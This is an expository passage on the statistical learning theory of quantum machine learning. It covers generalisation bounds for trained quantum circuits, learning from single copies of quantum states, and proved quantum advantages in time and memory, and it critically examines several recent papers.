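1. A gate rotates the qubit from |0⟩ by the angle x, which gives the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩. This step encodes the input.
2. The adjustable gate rotates the qubit by a further angle θ, so that x + θ takes the place of x.
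3. A measurement returns 0 with probability cos²((x + θ)/2). The computer records a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1.
4. The computer repeats these steps many times and averages the results. The average approaches f(x) = cos(x + θ), and its sign is the predicted label.
5. After doing this for every training example, an ordinary computer calculates the empirical risk and chooses a new θ.

Running the circuit can also show which way to move θ. The slope of f is half the difference between the outputs at θ + 90° and θ − 90°, so each adjustable gate needs two extra sets of runs per example. With 60 such gates, 30 examples and 1,000 runs per set, one update takes 3.6 million runs.

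The hypothesis class contains one function for each setting of the adjustable gates. In the one-qubit case, every hypothesis labels half of the circle +1 and the other half −1. These hypotheses can label some pairs of points in all four possible ways, but no three points in all eight, so the VC dimension is 2.

Larger circuits follow the same steps. One can write the encoded state as a matrix ρ(x), whose entries are products of pairs of amplitudes, and combine the adjustable gates with the final measurement into a second matrix O, called an observable. The output is then

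f(x) = Tr[O·ρ(x)],

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), so the circuit is a linear classifier on encoded states, and training changes only the weights.

The adjustable gates cannot repair a poor encoding. Hur (2026), in *When Quantum Meets AI*, expresses this limit using the trace distance D between the average encoded states of the two classes. D is 0 if the averages are identical and 1 if a measurement can separate them with certainty, and no later gate can increase it. When the classes are equally common, a single run gives the wrong label with an average probability of at least (1 − D)/2. For images of the digits 0 and 1, a standard encoding had a D of about 0.27, so this lower bound was 36.5 per cent. Hur trained a classical neural network to choose the encoding angles, which raised D to about 0.84 and reduced the bound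 to 8 per cent.

Averaging many runs can bring the error below this floor. A circuit that gives the right label in 55 per cent of runs on every input has a single-run error of 45 per cent, but averaging enough runs gives the right label almost every time.

### Errors from a finite number of runs

The number of runs needed depends on how far the exact output is from zero. Suppose the exact output is 0.1, so 55 per cent of runs give +1. A majority vote of 101 runs returns the wrong sign about 16 per cent of the time, while a vote of 1,001 runs does so less than 0.1 per cent of the time. An output of size γ needs on the order of 1/γ² runs.

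This noise enters the empirical risk in a way that depends on the loss. The linear loss (1 − y·f(x))/2 is the probability that a single run gives the wrong label, so the fraction of wrong runs estimates it without bias. The squared loss behaves differently. If s runs give the average f̂, the expected value of (f̂ − y)² is

(f − y)² + (1 − f²)/s.

With 100 runs, the second term adds 0.01 when the output is near zero and nothing when it is +1 or −1. Training on the noisy loss therefore slightly favours circuits with outputs close to +1 or −1, unless the learner estimates the second term and subtracts it.

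If measurement noise shifts each circuit's measured empirical risk by at most η, the circuit with the lowest measured value has a true empirical risk within 2η of the minimum. The ERM guarantee on its excess risk therefore weakens by at most 2η.

Running a circuit more times on each example cannot make up for having too few examples. With 30 examples and 1,000 runs on each, measurement noise gives the average linear loss a standard deviation of at most 0.3 percentage points. The random choice of the 30 examples can contribute a standard deviation of up to 9 points, and even a million runs on each would not reduce that figure.

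### Counting adjustable gates

An n-qubit state has 2ⁿ amplitudes, so one might expect a circuit to need exponentially many examples. Caro, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in quantum machine learning from few training data*, proved that the number of adjustable gates matters instead. With T adjustable gates, each acting on a few qubits, and m examples, the generalisation gap is with high probability at most of order

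√(T·ln T/m).

The proof reduces the infinite class to a finite one by rounding the gates. A small change in one gate causes a similarly small change in the output, because the later gates preserve lengths and cannot magnify it. Rounding each of T gates to within about ε/T therefore moves the output by at most about ε. Each gate is a small matrix, so the number of rounded versions of one gate is a fixed power of T/ε. The logarithm of the number of rounded circuits is then of order T·ln(T/ε), and the union bound applies as it did for the 1,000 word rules. Chaining, the method behind the best classical bounds, refines this argument by combining many levels of rounding.

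Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal Prediction Error Estimation for Quantum Machine Learning Models*, use an explicit version of this count, 16T·ln(7T/ε), for circuits with T two-qubit gates and an observable of size 1. The growth in T is mild, but the constants are large. For 60 gates and ε = 0.05, the count is about 8,700. Under the linear loss, the union bound then requires about 434,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 15 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence.

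Many circuits use the same adjustable gate in several places. If each of T independent gates appears up to M times, Caro and colleagues replace ln T in the bound with ln(MT). They treat repeated runs as copies of one circuit with shared gates, so the same change applies. For 60 gates, going from 1,000 runs to a million increases the bound by only about 28 per cent.

A quantum convolutional network applies the same gates to neighbouring qubits across a layer, discards some of the qubits, and repeats until only a few remain. Because each layer shares its gates, the number of independent gates grows only with the logarithm of the number of qubits. Caro and colleagues trained such a network in simulation to recognise phases of matter, which are types of order such as ferromagnetism. Each input was a ground state, the lowest-energy state of a chain of magnetic particles, and the label named one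 of four phases. With 16 qubits and 30 training states, the network used 8,192 measurement results for each prediction. As the training set grew, training accuracy quickly became a good guide to accuracy on 10,000 new states.

A further theorem accounts for how far training moves each gate. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates, and training changes 20 of them substantially and the rest by only 0.00001 each. With 10,000 examples, the expression in the bound falls from 0.83 to 0.13, before constants. A circuit with more gates than examples can still have a small generalisation gap if most gates hardly move. Caro and colleagues also let the training procedure add and remove gates, which adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of available designs. Structural risk minimisation adds the same kind of term for choosing among classes.

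None of these theorems guarantees a low training error. Whether an optimiser can find good gate settings is a separate question.

### Limits set by the encoding and the observable

A circuit's capacity can also be bounded by the number of times it encodes the input. In the one-qubit circuit, the output is always a combination of cos x and sin x, whatever adjustable gates come after the encoding. If x enters through r such rotations, with any adjustable gates between them, the output is a sum of waves with frequencies 0, 1, ..., r and has 2r + 1 coefficients. The outputs of a circuit that encodes x three times therefore come from a seven-dimensional space of curves, and the VC dimension of their signs is at most 7, even if the circuit has 1,000 adjustable gates.

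Matthias Caro, Elies Gil-Fuster and three co-authors turned this observation into encoding-dependent bounds in 2021. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bound for Supervised Quantum Machine Learning*, restate one for inputs with d features, each encoded on k qubits with as many different frequencies as possible. Apart from logarithms, the gap is of order √(F/m), where

F = (2ᵏ(2ᵏ − 1)/2 + 1)ᵈ.

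For six features, F is 64 with one-qubit encodings and about 595 million with three-qubit encodings. This bound does not depend on the number of adjustable gates. The gate-counting bound also holds, so one can use whichever is smaller. The gate-counting bound is better for a circuit with a rich encoding and few gates, while the bound based on F is better for a deep circuit with a simple encoding.

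*Structural risk minimization for quantum linear classifiers* (2023) proves that two properties of a model's observables closely control its capacity. The first is the dimension r of the smallest space that contains the images of all the observables the model can use. An observable confined to an r-dimensional space has r² adjustable numbers, so the formula for half-spaces limits the VC dimension to r² + 1. The second is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes of an observable's entries. It corresponds to the length of the weight vector in a classical linear function. If the norm is at most B, the Rademacher complexity of the outputs is at most B/√m.

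Measuring one qubit of an n-qubit circuit, with results +1 and −1, gives an observable with norm √(2ⁿ), which is 32 for ten qubits and 1,024 for twenty. A learner can restrict the observables to a smaller space or penalise their norm to build the nested classes that structural risk minimisation needs. The same paper proves that the size of this space and the norm also control how well the model can fit its training examples, so a tighter limit on either may raise the training error.

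### Two rates for two quantities

Two papers from 2025 measure different things and reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about whether the number of gates matters. Chen and colleagues derive a rate of T/m, while Wang and Wu conclude that sample size dominates and that the number of gates has no significant effect.

Chen and colleagues use "prediction error" to mean the excess risk of ERM under the squared loss, whereas Wang and Wu bound the generalisation gap. As in the classical results based on localised Rademacher complexity, excess risk can fall faster than the gap, because variation between samples affects similar circuits in similar ways.

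The upper bound of T/m also requires the best circuit's output to equal the average label at each input, a condition the proof uses but the theorem does not state. The one-qubit circuit shows how the bound can fail without it. Let x be uniform on the circle and let the labels be nearly fair coin tosses, with an average of b·cos x. The best setting is θ = 0, but the circuit can produce only waves of height 1, so it cannot match an average of height b. A setting θ has an excess risk of b·(1 − cos θ). If b = 1/√m, the sample is too noisy to locate the best θ reliably, and the average excess risk is roughly 0.6/√m, rather than of order 1/m as the bound would give for one adjustable gate.

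When the condition holds, the rate is close to the best possible. Chen and colleagues add normal noise to the output of an unknown circuit and show that, in the worst case, no method based on a circuit with a single encoding step can achieve an excess risk below order T/m. Ordinary linear regression has the same rate, with the number of weights in place of T. The constants again limit practical use, because for 60 gates the explicit upper bound guarantees an excess risk of 0.1 only with tens of millions of examples.

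Two simulations tested the rate. In the first, a one-qubit circuit fitted a smooth curve from between 6 and 400 points, and its error grew in proportion to T and to 1/m. In the second, the error of a nine-qubit convolutional network was also proportional to 1/m. However, the network's training states came from a single line in the space of magnetic couplings and its test states came from the surrounding plane, so this experiment did not test the theorem, which concerns new examples from the training distribution.

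Wang and Wu's claim is stronger. For yes-or-no labels, they state that the gap is at most

1/√m + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

for circuits with any number of qubits and gates. With 2,000 examples and 90 per cent confidence, this is 10.4 percentage points.

The bound cannot hold so generally. A counterexample uses 524,288 mutually orthogonal states of 20 qubits, half the maximum. However these states are labelled, some circuit makes the first qubit read 0 for every state labelled +1 and 1 for every state labelled −1. If the labels are random and 2,000 training examples are drawn, some circuit fits all of these and answers +1 on every other state. It is wrong about half the time on fresh examples, so its generalisation gap is about 50 percentage points.

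The proof goes wrong where it sums products of outputs over pairs of training examples, with each product multiplied by a random sign. It replaces every product with 1, which is not a valid upper bound when the sign is negative. It also ignores that the maximising circuit depends on the signs.

Using the Frobenius norm fixes the argument but makes the bound depend on the number of qubits again. With n qubits and m examples, the Rademacher complexity of the outputs is then at most √(2ⁿ/m). For six qubits, 2,000 examples and the linear loss, this bounds the gap at 26 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of gates, but for 20 qubits the bound is vacuous.

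Wang and Wu tested six-qubit circuits on phase recognition. With 2,000 training states, they increased the number of gates from 360 to 9,000 and found little change in the generalisation gap. This result does not extend to circuits with more qubits, because an arbitrary operation on six qubits has only 4,095 free parameters, so at some point extra gates no longer add new hypotheses.

The table ignores logarithms and constants.

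| Basis of the bound | Quantity bounded | Order | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gates (Caro and colleagues) | Gap | √(T/m) | T gates, each on a few qubits |
| Frequencies in the encoding | Gap | √(F/m) | Classical inputs |
| Norm of the observable | Gap | √(2ⁿ/m) | Linear loss, one of n qubits measured |
| Number of gates (Chen and colleagues) | Excess risk of ERM | T/m | Squared loss, best circuit gives the average label |

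### Random labels on quantum states

In 2024 Elies Gil-Fuster, Jens Eisert and Carlos Bravo-Prieto ran a quantum version of the random-label experiment on classical networks. Their quantum convolutional networks, the kind that recognise phases of matter well from few examples, fitted random labels perfectly and also fitted random states.

As in the classical case, a capacity bound must be loose enough to allow for the memorised labels. With four equally likely labels, it must allow a gap of 75 percentage points at that sample size. This applies to bounds based on the number of gates, frequencies or dimensions, because shuffling the labels changes none of these numbers.

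Gate-counting bounds are already vacuous for a few dozen examples, so the experiment confirms that they do not explain good performance with such small training sets, such as the 30 states used in the 16-qubit simulation by Caro and colleagues.

Wang and Wu object that Gil-Fuster and his co-authors used extremely small data sets. In their own test with six qubits and up to 2,000 randomly labelled states, the training error rose as the sample grew, and the generalisation gap became small. The two findings are compatible because a six-qubit circuit has limited capacity and cannot fit random labels on an ever larger sample. Capacity bounds can become informative once the sample is too large for the circuit to fit random labels, but quantum experiments often use much smaller samples.

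### Margins and PAC-Bayes bounds

Some property of the trained network might distinguish learning from memorisation even if capacity does not. Hur uses the margin, which is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other. A margin bound replaces the training error with the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most some threshold γ, then adds a capacity term that shrinks as γ grows. Two networks with zero training error can therefore have different bounds.

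Hur trained eight-qubit convolutional networks with one, five and nine layers on phase recognition, with 0, 50 and 100 per cent of the labels randomised. As the proportion of random labels rose, the margins shrank and the generalisation gap widened. The median margin also tracked the gap when Hur varied the number of layers and the gate arrangement. Parameter counts were inconsistent or moved in the opposite direction, even when they included only parameters above a threshold. The comparison supports using margins to rank trained networks, but it does not show that the margin bound is small enough to certify any of them.

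The margin γ also affects how many times a circuit must be run. When γ is small, the two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities, and the number of runs needed to tell them apart grows as 1/γ². A network that memorises its labels with small margins therefore also needs many runs to read out its predictions.

*A PAC-Bayesian approach to generalization for quantum models* (Rodriguez-Grasa, Caro and colleagues, 2026) adapts the PAC-Bayes method, whose penalty grows with the distance between the learned model and a prior fixed in advance. It centres the prior on the completely depolarising channel, which turns every input into the same featureless state. A circuit close to this channel gives nearly the same output for all inputs, so it has little ability to memorise. Each layer has a matrix W that records how far training has moved the layer from the channel.

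The bound adds a penalty to the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ. The penalty grows with the size of the matrices W, the number of their nonzero entries, and how strongly later layers can amplify a small change in an earlier one. It is inversely proportional to γ and to √m. Moving towards the depolarising channel reduces the size of W but also brings the label probabilities closer together, which reduces the margins. The bound is therefore low only if a circuit achieves large margins while staying close to the depolarising channel.

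Part of this sensitivity disappears for standard circuits because their gates are reversible and preserve all the information in a state. The size of W for a fully reversible layer is therefore the same whatever parameter values training produces. The bound distinguishes solutions better when the circuit includes measurements partway through or other irreversible steps whose strength training can adjust. Rodriguez-Grasa and colleagues conclude that designers should add such steps because, when two circuits perform equally well in training, the more dissipative one has the better guarantee.

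The evidence for this advice is modest. It comes from 1,400 circuits of each of two types, trained on eight labelled ground states, with the gap measured on 1,000 others. The correlation between the gap and the main terms of the penalty was 0.26 for single-layer circuits with measurements partway through and 0.46 for convolutional networks. In a linear fit, those terms account for about 7 and 21 per cent of the variation in the gap, respectively.

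Eight examples are also far too few for the theorem to give a guarantee. Even if the learned model coincided with the prior, the underlying inequality would add almost 4 to the risk at 95 per cent confidence, although risk cannot exceed 1. Getting this minimum penalty below 1 takes about 160 examples. The experiment therefore tests whether the bound's terms rank circuits correctly, which they do weakly.

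### When each example is a single quantum state

In the phase-recognition experiments, the learner can prepare a training state again for each new run. If each example is instead a single copy of an unknown state, ERM has a difficulty with no classical counterpart.

Suppose one hypothesis measures a qubit directly, and another applies a Hadamard gate before measuring. If the qubit is in the state |0⟩, the direct measurement always returns 0. But if the learner scores the second hypothesis first and then undoes the Hadamard gate, the qubit is left in an equal superposition, and the direct measurement returns 0 or 1 at random. Scoring one hypothesis can therefore spoil the example for the next, whereas classical ERM scores every hypothesis on the same sample.

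The simplest solution is to use fresh examples for each hypothesis, but this takes far more examples. For 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the classical guarantee requires 9,765 examples because all the hypotheses share them. With separate samples, the learner needs 9.8 million, because the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses rather than to its logarithm.

Abram Magner and Arun Padakandla redesigned ERM to need fewer examples. Their method partitions the class into groups of compatible measurements, meaning that a single joint measurement can supply the results of every measurement in a group, and uses separate data for each group. If the 1,000 hypotheses fall into ten such groups, 97,650 examples are enough. The sample size then depends on which measurements are compatible as well as on the capacity of the class.

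The learner can also record measurements that are useful for many hypotheses. On one qubit, the average result of any measurement with outcomes +1 and −1 is a weighted sum of the averages for three fixed measurements, so the learner can divide its copies among these three and calculate every score afterwards. For n qubits, a complete record needs 3ⁿ combinations of settings, so the method suits small systems or hypotheses that depend on only a few qubits.

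Some information cannot be recovered from single copies of a quantum state, whatever measurement the learner uses. *Analysis of the sample complexity for PAC-learning functions defined over quantum states* gives an example with four equally likely states: |0⟩, |1⟩ and the two states that a Hadamard gate makes from them, |+⟩ and |−⟩. One rule labels |0⟩ and |1⟩ as 1 and the others as 0, and another rule does the opposite. An equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ gives the same results as an equal mixture of |+⟩ and |−⟩ under every measurement, so the learner cannot work out which rule is correct from any number of labelled examples. This is true even though the rules disagree on every input and the class of all labellings of these four states has a VC dimension of only 4.

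The difficulty disappears if each example contains enough copies of its state. For a finite set of states and a class of finite VC dimension d, the sample complexity then returns to the classical order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The number of copies needed depends on how similar the states are. For the four states above, six copies per example are enough.

Single copies can also suffice if the possible states are linearly independent. The required sample size is then larger than the classical one by at most a factor of order 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the states. Orthogonal states have λ = 1 and behave like classical inputs. For two states with an inner product of 0.9, λ is 0.1, so the sample size increases by at most a factor of order ten.

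Linearly dependent states can change how the sample size grows with accuracy. The same paper constructs a learnable class that needs at least order 1/ε² examples even though some rule in the class is perfect. Classical learners need that many only in the agnostic setting.

If the set of possible states is infinite, learning can fail even with many copies. Suppose the class contains only two rules, which are exact opposites, and some states with different labels are almost identical. With written descriptions of the states, a single example would identify the right rule. If each example instead supplies a single copy of one of two states whose squared inner product is 0.99, the learner needs more than 320 examples to be 99 per cent sure. The number grows as the states get closer, and a worst-case distribution can use states that are arbitrarily close, so no fixed number of copies and examples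 is enough for every distribution. Restricting the permitted distributions could remove such cases, which depend on inputs extremely close to the boundary between labels.

Analysing a particular learner can avoid some of this worst-case reasoning. In 2024, Matthias Caro, Tom Gur and three co-authors extended the classical mutual-information bounds to quantum data. They bound the average generalisation gap using classical and quantum measures of how strongly the learned hypothesis depends on the training data. A learner whose measurements extract little information about its training sample therefore has a small average gap, even if its hypothesis class is very large. Wang and Wu object that these measures are difficult to compute or estimate, which limits their use for checking a trained circuit.

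## Proved quantum savings in computing time and memory

The guarantees for trained circuits do not bound the time needed to find good gate settings. Classical ERM has the same difficulty, because finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors can take far longer than collecting the data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but checking the hypotheses one by one takes time proportional to their number.

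Suppose the mail provider records 100 yes-or-no features of each message, and each rule for flagging messages requires, forbids or ignores each feature. There are 3¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If one of them is perfect, 2,290 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, but no computer could score every rule.

A shortcut for this class is to start with a list that both requires and forbids every feature, then delete each condition that some spam message in the sample violates. This takes one pass through the data, and if a perfect rule exists, the remaining list makes no mistakes on the sample.

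Valiant's original definition of PAC learning required an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, as this one does. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) also counts the time needed to apply the hypothesis, because otherwise a learner could return the raw training data with an instruction to search for a good rule whenever a new message arrives.

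### When finding the best rule is intractable

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) flags a message that satisfies at least one of several terms, each a list of conditions like the one above. With 20 features and three terms, there are about 3⁶⁰ formulas, so about 1,400 examples are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this class to show that a proper learner's search can be intractable even with plenty of data.

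The search is at least as hard as colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. In the proof, each point gets its own feature and a spam message that has every feature except that one. Each link gets a legitimate message that lacks the features of both linked points.

If a valid colouring exists, the red term can require the features of all points that are not red, and the other two terms can follow the same rule. The spam message for a red point then satisfies the red term, which does not require the one missing feature. The message for a link satisfies no term, because its two points have different colours and so every term requires at least one of the missing features. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits all the messages gives a valid colouring, in which each point takes the colour of a term that its message satisfies.

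A fast proper learner could therefore colour networks quickly. Three-colouring is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no fast method for three-colouring exists.

An improper learner avoids the difficulty by rewriting the formula. "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". A three-term formula can likewise be rewritten as a list of requirements, each met by any one of three conditions. With 20 features there are 40 conditions and 64,000 ordered triples of them. The learner treats each triple as a new feature and applies the deletion method. The resulting rule need not be a three-term formula. This approach saves time but needs more data, because the new class is much larger and raises the standard bound to about 887,000 examples.

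For half-spaces, a larger class may not help. If some half-space labels every example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. For the agnostic setting, Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Under this assumption, the paper proves that no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, is guaranteed to beat random guessing by even 1 over a fixed power of the dimension. This holds even when the best half-space's error tends to zero as the dimension grows.

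Tiegel arranges the inputs in thin parallel layers, with labels that alternate from one layer to the next. Anyone who knows the direction perpendicular to the layers can correctly label almost every input with a polynomial, which becomes a half-space when each product of coordinates is treated as a separate feature. To anyone else, the data look like normally distributed inputs with random labels. A fast learner that beat guessing could tell the layered data from such random data and would therefore solve the lattice problems.

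Learning is easier when the inputs follow a normal distribution, but the running time still rises steeply with the accuracy required. A known algorithm achieves an error within ε of the best half-space's in M dimensions in time M^O(1/ε²), and Tiegel proves that, under the same assumption, the exponent must grow almost this fast. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies the case where the half-space's boundary passes through the origin and bases its hardness result on a related problem about noisy linear equations.

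A fast quantum learner for Tiegel's data would also give a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. If those problems are hard for quantum computers, quantum learners face the same limit as classical ones.

### DNF formulas from quantum examples

Quantum computers may still save time on more specific tasks. Bshouty and Jackson's method learns polynomial-size DNF formulas in polynomial time from quantum examples with uniform inputs. The best known classical algorithm for learning them from ordinary random examples takes n^O(log n) steps for n input bits. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, that would be about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 bits.

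The comparison is with the best known classical algorithm, and a faster one may exist. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) cites evidence against an efficient classical learner for DNF formulas in general. Such a learner, even an improper one, could certify that random sets of logical constraints have no solution, which researchers believe is hard. But this evidence concerns learners that must handle arbitrary distributions, so it does not rule out a fast learner for uniform inputs.

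*Learning depth-3 circuits via quantum agnostic boosting* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates. The table gives the best known running times at fixed accuracy for formulas and circuits of polynomial size, with uniform inputs.

| Class | Ordinary random examples | Classical learner chooses the inputs | Quantum examples |
|---|---|---|---|
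| DNF formulas | n^O(log n) | polynomial | polynomial |
| Three-layer circuits | n^O(log² n) | n^O(log n · log log n) | n^O(log n · log log n) |

In both rows, a classical learner that can choose its inputs and ask for their labels does about as well as a quantum learner with quantum examples. The quantum learner therefore has an advantage only over classical learners that must accept random inputs.

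### A task based on discrete logarithms

A comparison of quantum and classical learners is easier to interpret when both receive ordinary data. Chang and Cerezo note that several promised speedups for practical problems disappeared after researchers found classical algorithms that matched them. In *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning*, Liu, Arunachalam and Temme (2020) prove a separation between quantum and classical learners without relying on special access to data. Their proof rests on one assumption from cryptography.

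The task uses the powers of a number g, taken as remainders after division by a prime p. For a suitable g, these powers include every number from 1 to p − 1, and the discrete logarithm of x is the exponent k for which gᵏ leaves remainder x. With p = 11 and g = 2, the powers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. The first five get the label +1 and the rest get −1. The labels form two blocks when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, but they look random when the numbers run from 1 to 10: +, +, −, +, +, −, −, +, −, −.

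The logarithms lie on a circle, and a secret starting point determines which half is labelled +1. This class has a VC dimension of 2, and about 106 examples are enough for a risk of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. A classical learner with unlimited time would succeed, but no known classical algorithm computes discrete logarithms in time polynomial in the number of digits of p, whereas Shor's quantum algorithm does.

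The labelled examples do not make the problem easier for a classical computer, because it can generate them itself without computing a logarithm. It chooses k at random, calculates gᵏ and sets the label from k. A fast classical learner could therefore use such examples to learn to tell which half of the circle a logarithm lies in. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali had already proved that doing this slightly better than guessing is as hard as computing the whole logarithm. So if discrete logarithms are hard for classical computers, no efficient classical learner can beat guessing by 1 over a fixed power of the number of digits.

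Liu and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard method that finds a linear separator with a large margin from a table of similarities between examples, although a quantum learner could simply compute the logarithm of each example. Their circuit turns x into an equal superposition of x, xg, xg² and so on, whose logarithms cover an arc of the circle starting at the logarithm of x. The similarity of two inputs is the squared overlap of their arcs, which the learner estimates by repeated runs. With probability at least 2/3, training produces a rule that labels at least 99 per cent of inputs correctly, despite the noise from a finite number of runs.

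The circuit that encodes the data contains Shor's algorithm, so it needs an error-corrected quantum computer, and it has the hidden structure of the task built into it. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026) describes a later version that compares only small parts of the encoded states, under the same assumption. In the version by Liu and colleagues, each prediction also requires a quantum computer. In an older separation by Rocco Servedio and Steven Gortler, which assumes that factoring is hard for classical computers, the learner uses a quantum computer only for training, works for every distribution and returns a classical circuit.

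### A time separation without assumptions

Oliveira's super-polynomial separation between quantum and classical learners holds without any hardness assumption and concerns rules that do only slightly better than guessing. The quantum advantage comes from a part of the quantum example that ordinary Fourier sampling discards.

This part, in which the label qubit is 0 after the Hadamard gate, is the same for every target. Oliveira's learner keeps it as a fixed reference, and its interference with the rest of the state makes the probabilities depend on the sign of each correlation. The learner ends up with a quadratic rule, which selects some input bits and some products of two bits and labels the input by whether their sum is odd. Let Z be the correlation between a rule and the target, multiplied by 2^(n/2). The learner chooses each rule with probability proportional to

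(1 + Z)².

A rule with Z = 0.5 is therefore nine times as likely as one with Z = −0.5. Quadratic rules vary enough that a constant fraction of them have a correlation of order 2^(−n/2), rather than a few having nearly all of it. With m examples, a majority vote among m such rules beats guessing by a margin of order √(m/2ⁿ), and it fails with probability of order 1/m.

For the classical lower bound, suppose the target's labels are independent fair coin tosses. After q queries, the learner fixes a rule. The labels of the other inputs are still independent coin tosses, so the rule is as likely to score below half on those inputs as above it. Even if the rule labels all q queried inputs correctly, this adds only q/2 to a score of half the 2ⁿ inputs. To reach an accuracy of 1/2 + γ more than half the time, the learner therefore needs at least 2γ·2ⁿ queries, which is of order 2^(n/2) when γ is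 of order 2^(−n/2).

The separation extends to larger edges when the label depends on only d of the n input bits, where d grows slightly faster than log n. With 1,000 input bits, this could raise the edge from the order of 10⁻¹⁵¹ to about 10⁻³⁰. Polynomial-time classical learners fail even when the edge and success probability required of them are both much lower than the quantum learner's. The targets are arbitrary functions of the d bits, and some may need very large circuits. If sufficiently secure one-way functions exist, the separation also holds for targets with small circuits.

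ERM links a robust separation at useful accuracy to the open question of whether BPP contains NP. Suppose a quantum learner reached an edge of 1/n² in polynomial time and returned an ordinary circuit. That circuit would have polynomial size, so for every target in the class, some small circuit would have an edge of 1/n².

A classical learner could search for this circuit by running ERM over all circuits of that size. The logarithm of their number is polynomial, so polynomially many examples would be enough to come within 1/(2n²) of the best one. Only the search might be slow, but deciding whether some small circuit makes at most a given number of training errors is an NP problem, because such a circuit is easy to check. If randomised classical algorithms could solve every NP problem efficiently, the classical learner would find such a circuit and get at least half the quantum learner's edge.

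A proof that classical learners cannot do even that would therefore show that NP is not contained in BPP. Oliveira reaches a slightly stronger conclusion by using a known average-case learner instead of ERM. The argument does not apply to edges smaller than 1/n^k for every k, because ERM would then need more than polynomially many examples.

### Processing each record once

Memory savings can be proved for a more familiar task. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) consider a machine that receives random records from a training set too large for it to store. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, uses each record once and discards it.

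The simplest case is a list of N inputs with yes-or-no labels. Many quantum algorithms need an operation that reverses the sign of every input labelled 1. The computer builds this operation from M random records by rotating an input's amplitude by 180°·N/M each time that input appears with label 1. Each input appears about M/N times, so the rotations add up to about 180°, which reverses the sign. With 1,000 inputs and a million records, each rotation is 0.18°, and the total for an input labelled 1 is 180°, give or take about 6°. Ten qubits are enough to hold the input.

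The error of one such operation is of order N/M. An algorithm that uses it Q times needs fresh records and a smaller error for each use, so the number of records grows as N·Q². Zhao and colleagues prove that this growth rate is the best possible. Because sketching has to cover the whole list many times, it saves memory but does not reduce the amount of labelled data.

The classification theorem concerns a least-squares classifier, which chooses a vector of weights by minimising the squared training error plus a penalty on the vector's length. The quantum computer sketches the table of features and the labels, then prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the weights. It measures many copies of this state in randomly chosen ways. An ordinary computer can then use the results to estimate the classifier's decision for any new input with few non-zero features.

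In the theorem, both machines receive the same number of random records, which is of order N up to logarithmic factors for N training items with D features. A quantum machine whose size is polynomial in log D reproduces the classifier's decisions with high probability. A classical machine of size D^0.99 cannot do noticeably better than guessing on the hardest data, even with unlimited computing time.

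The lower bound relies on data that Zhao and colleagues build from a property that takes a few quantum queries to estimate but almost N classical ones. Each useful fact is spread over two blocks of about N records, so the machine must keep part of it in memory between blocks. A machine with S bits of memory that reads M records can carry about S·M/N useful bits between blocks in total. If M is close to N, S must therefore be close to N too, and in sparse data N and D are of similar size.

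If the training data keep changing while the correct decisions stay the same, a classical machine of size D^0.99 needs super-polynomially more records. A classical machine that can store the whole data set does not need these extra records. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine would take a comparable number of steps and might be faster in practice.

The theorem requires every row and column of the feature table to have few non-zero entries, and the new input must not lie too close to the classifier's boundary. The explicit bound on the number of records includes a factor of s⁷, where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column. If s is 10, that factor alone is ten million. The theorem assumes that s grows no faster than a power of log D. This is reasonable for describing growth rates, but the growth rate does not show that the number of records may be enormous.

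### Agreement with a classifier is not low risk

In this theorem, an answer for a new input is correct if it matches the least-squares classifier's decision, regardless of the input's true label. If the classifier has a risk of 20 per cent, a machine that reproduces all its decisions also has a risk of 20 per cent. The theorem therefore shows that a quantum computer can carry out a form of regularised ERM in little memory. Establishing whether the resulting rule predicts well requires a bound, such as the one from stability, or a test on held-out data.

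Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on film reviews and measurements of gene activity (RNA) in blood cells. They used cross-validation, holding back each fifth of the data in turn. To compare methods at different memory sizes, they merged features at random into fewer and fewer groups. They report that the quantum method needs fewer than 60 logical (error-corrected) qubits. At matching performance, it uses about a million times less memory than methods that store the whole table, and about ten thousand times less than the streaming methods they tested.

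The researchers ran these tests by solving the least-squares problem on an ordinary computer, without running or simulating a quantum circuit. They relied on their proof that the quantum method converges to the same solution. The accuracy figures therefore show that the least-squares classifier works on these data, and the qubit counts come from a formula. For example, with 50,000 items, 400,000 features and at most 1,000 non-zero entries in any row or column, the formula gives 53 qubits plus one ordinary number. A streaming method that stores one weight per feature needs 400,000 numbers.

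The formula covers one prediction, and each further prediction requires a new run on fresh records. The comparison also allowed every method as many records and as much time as it needed.

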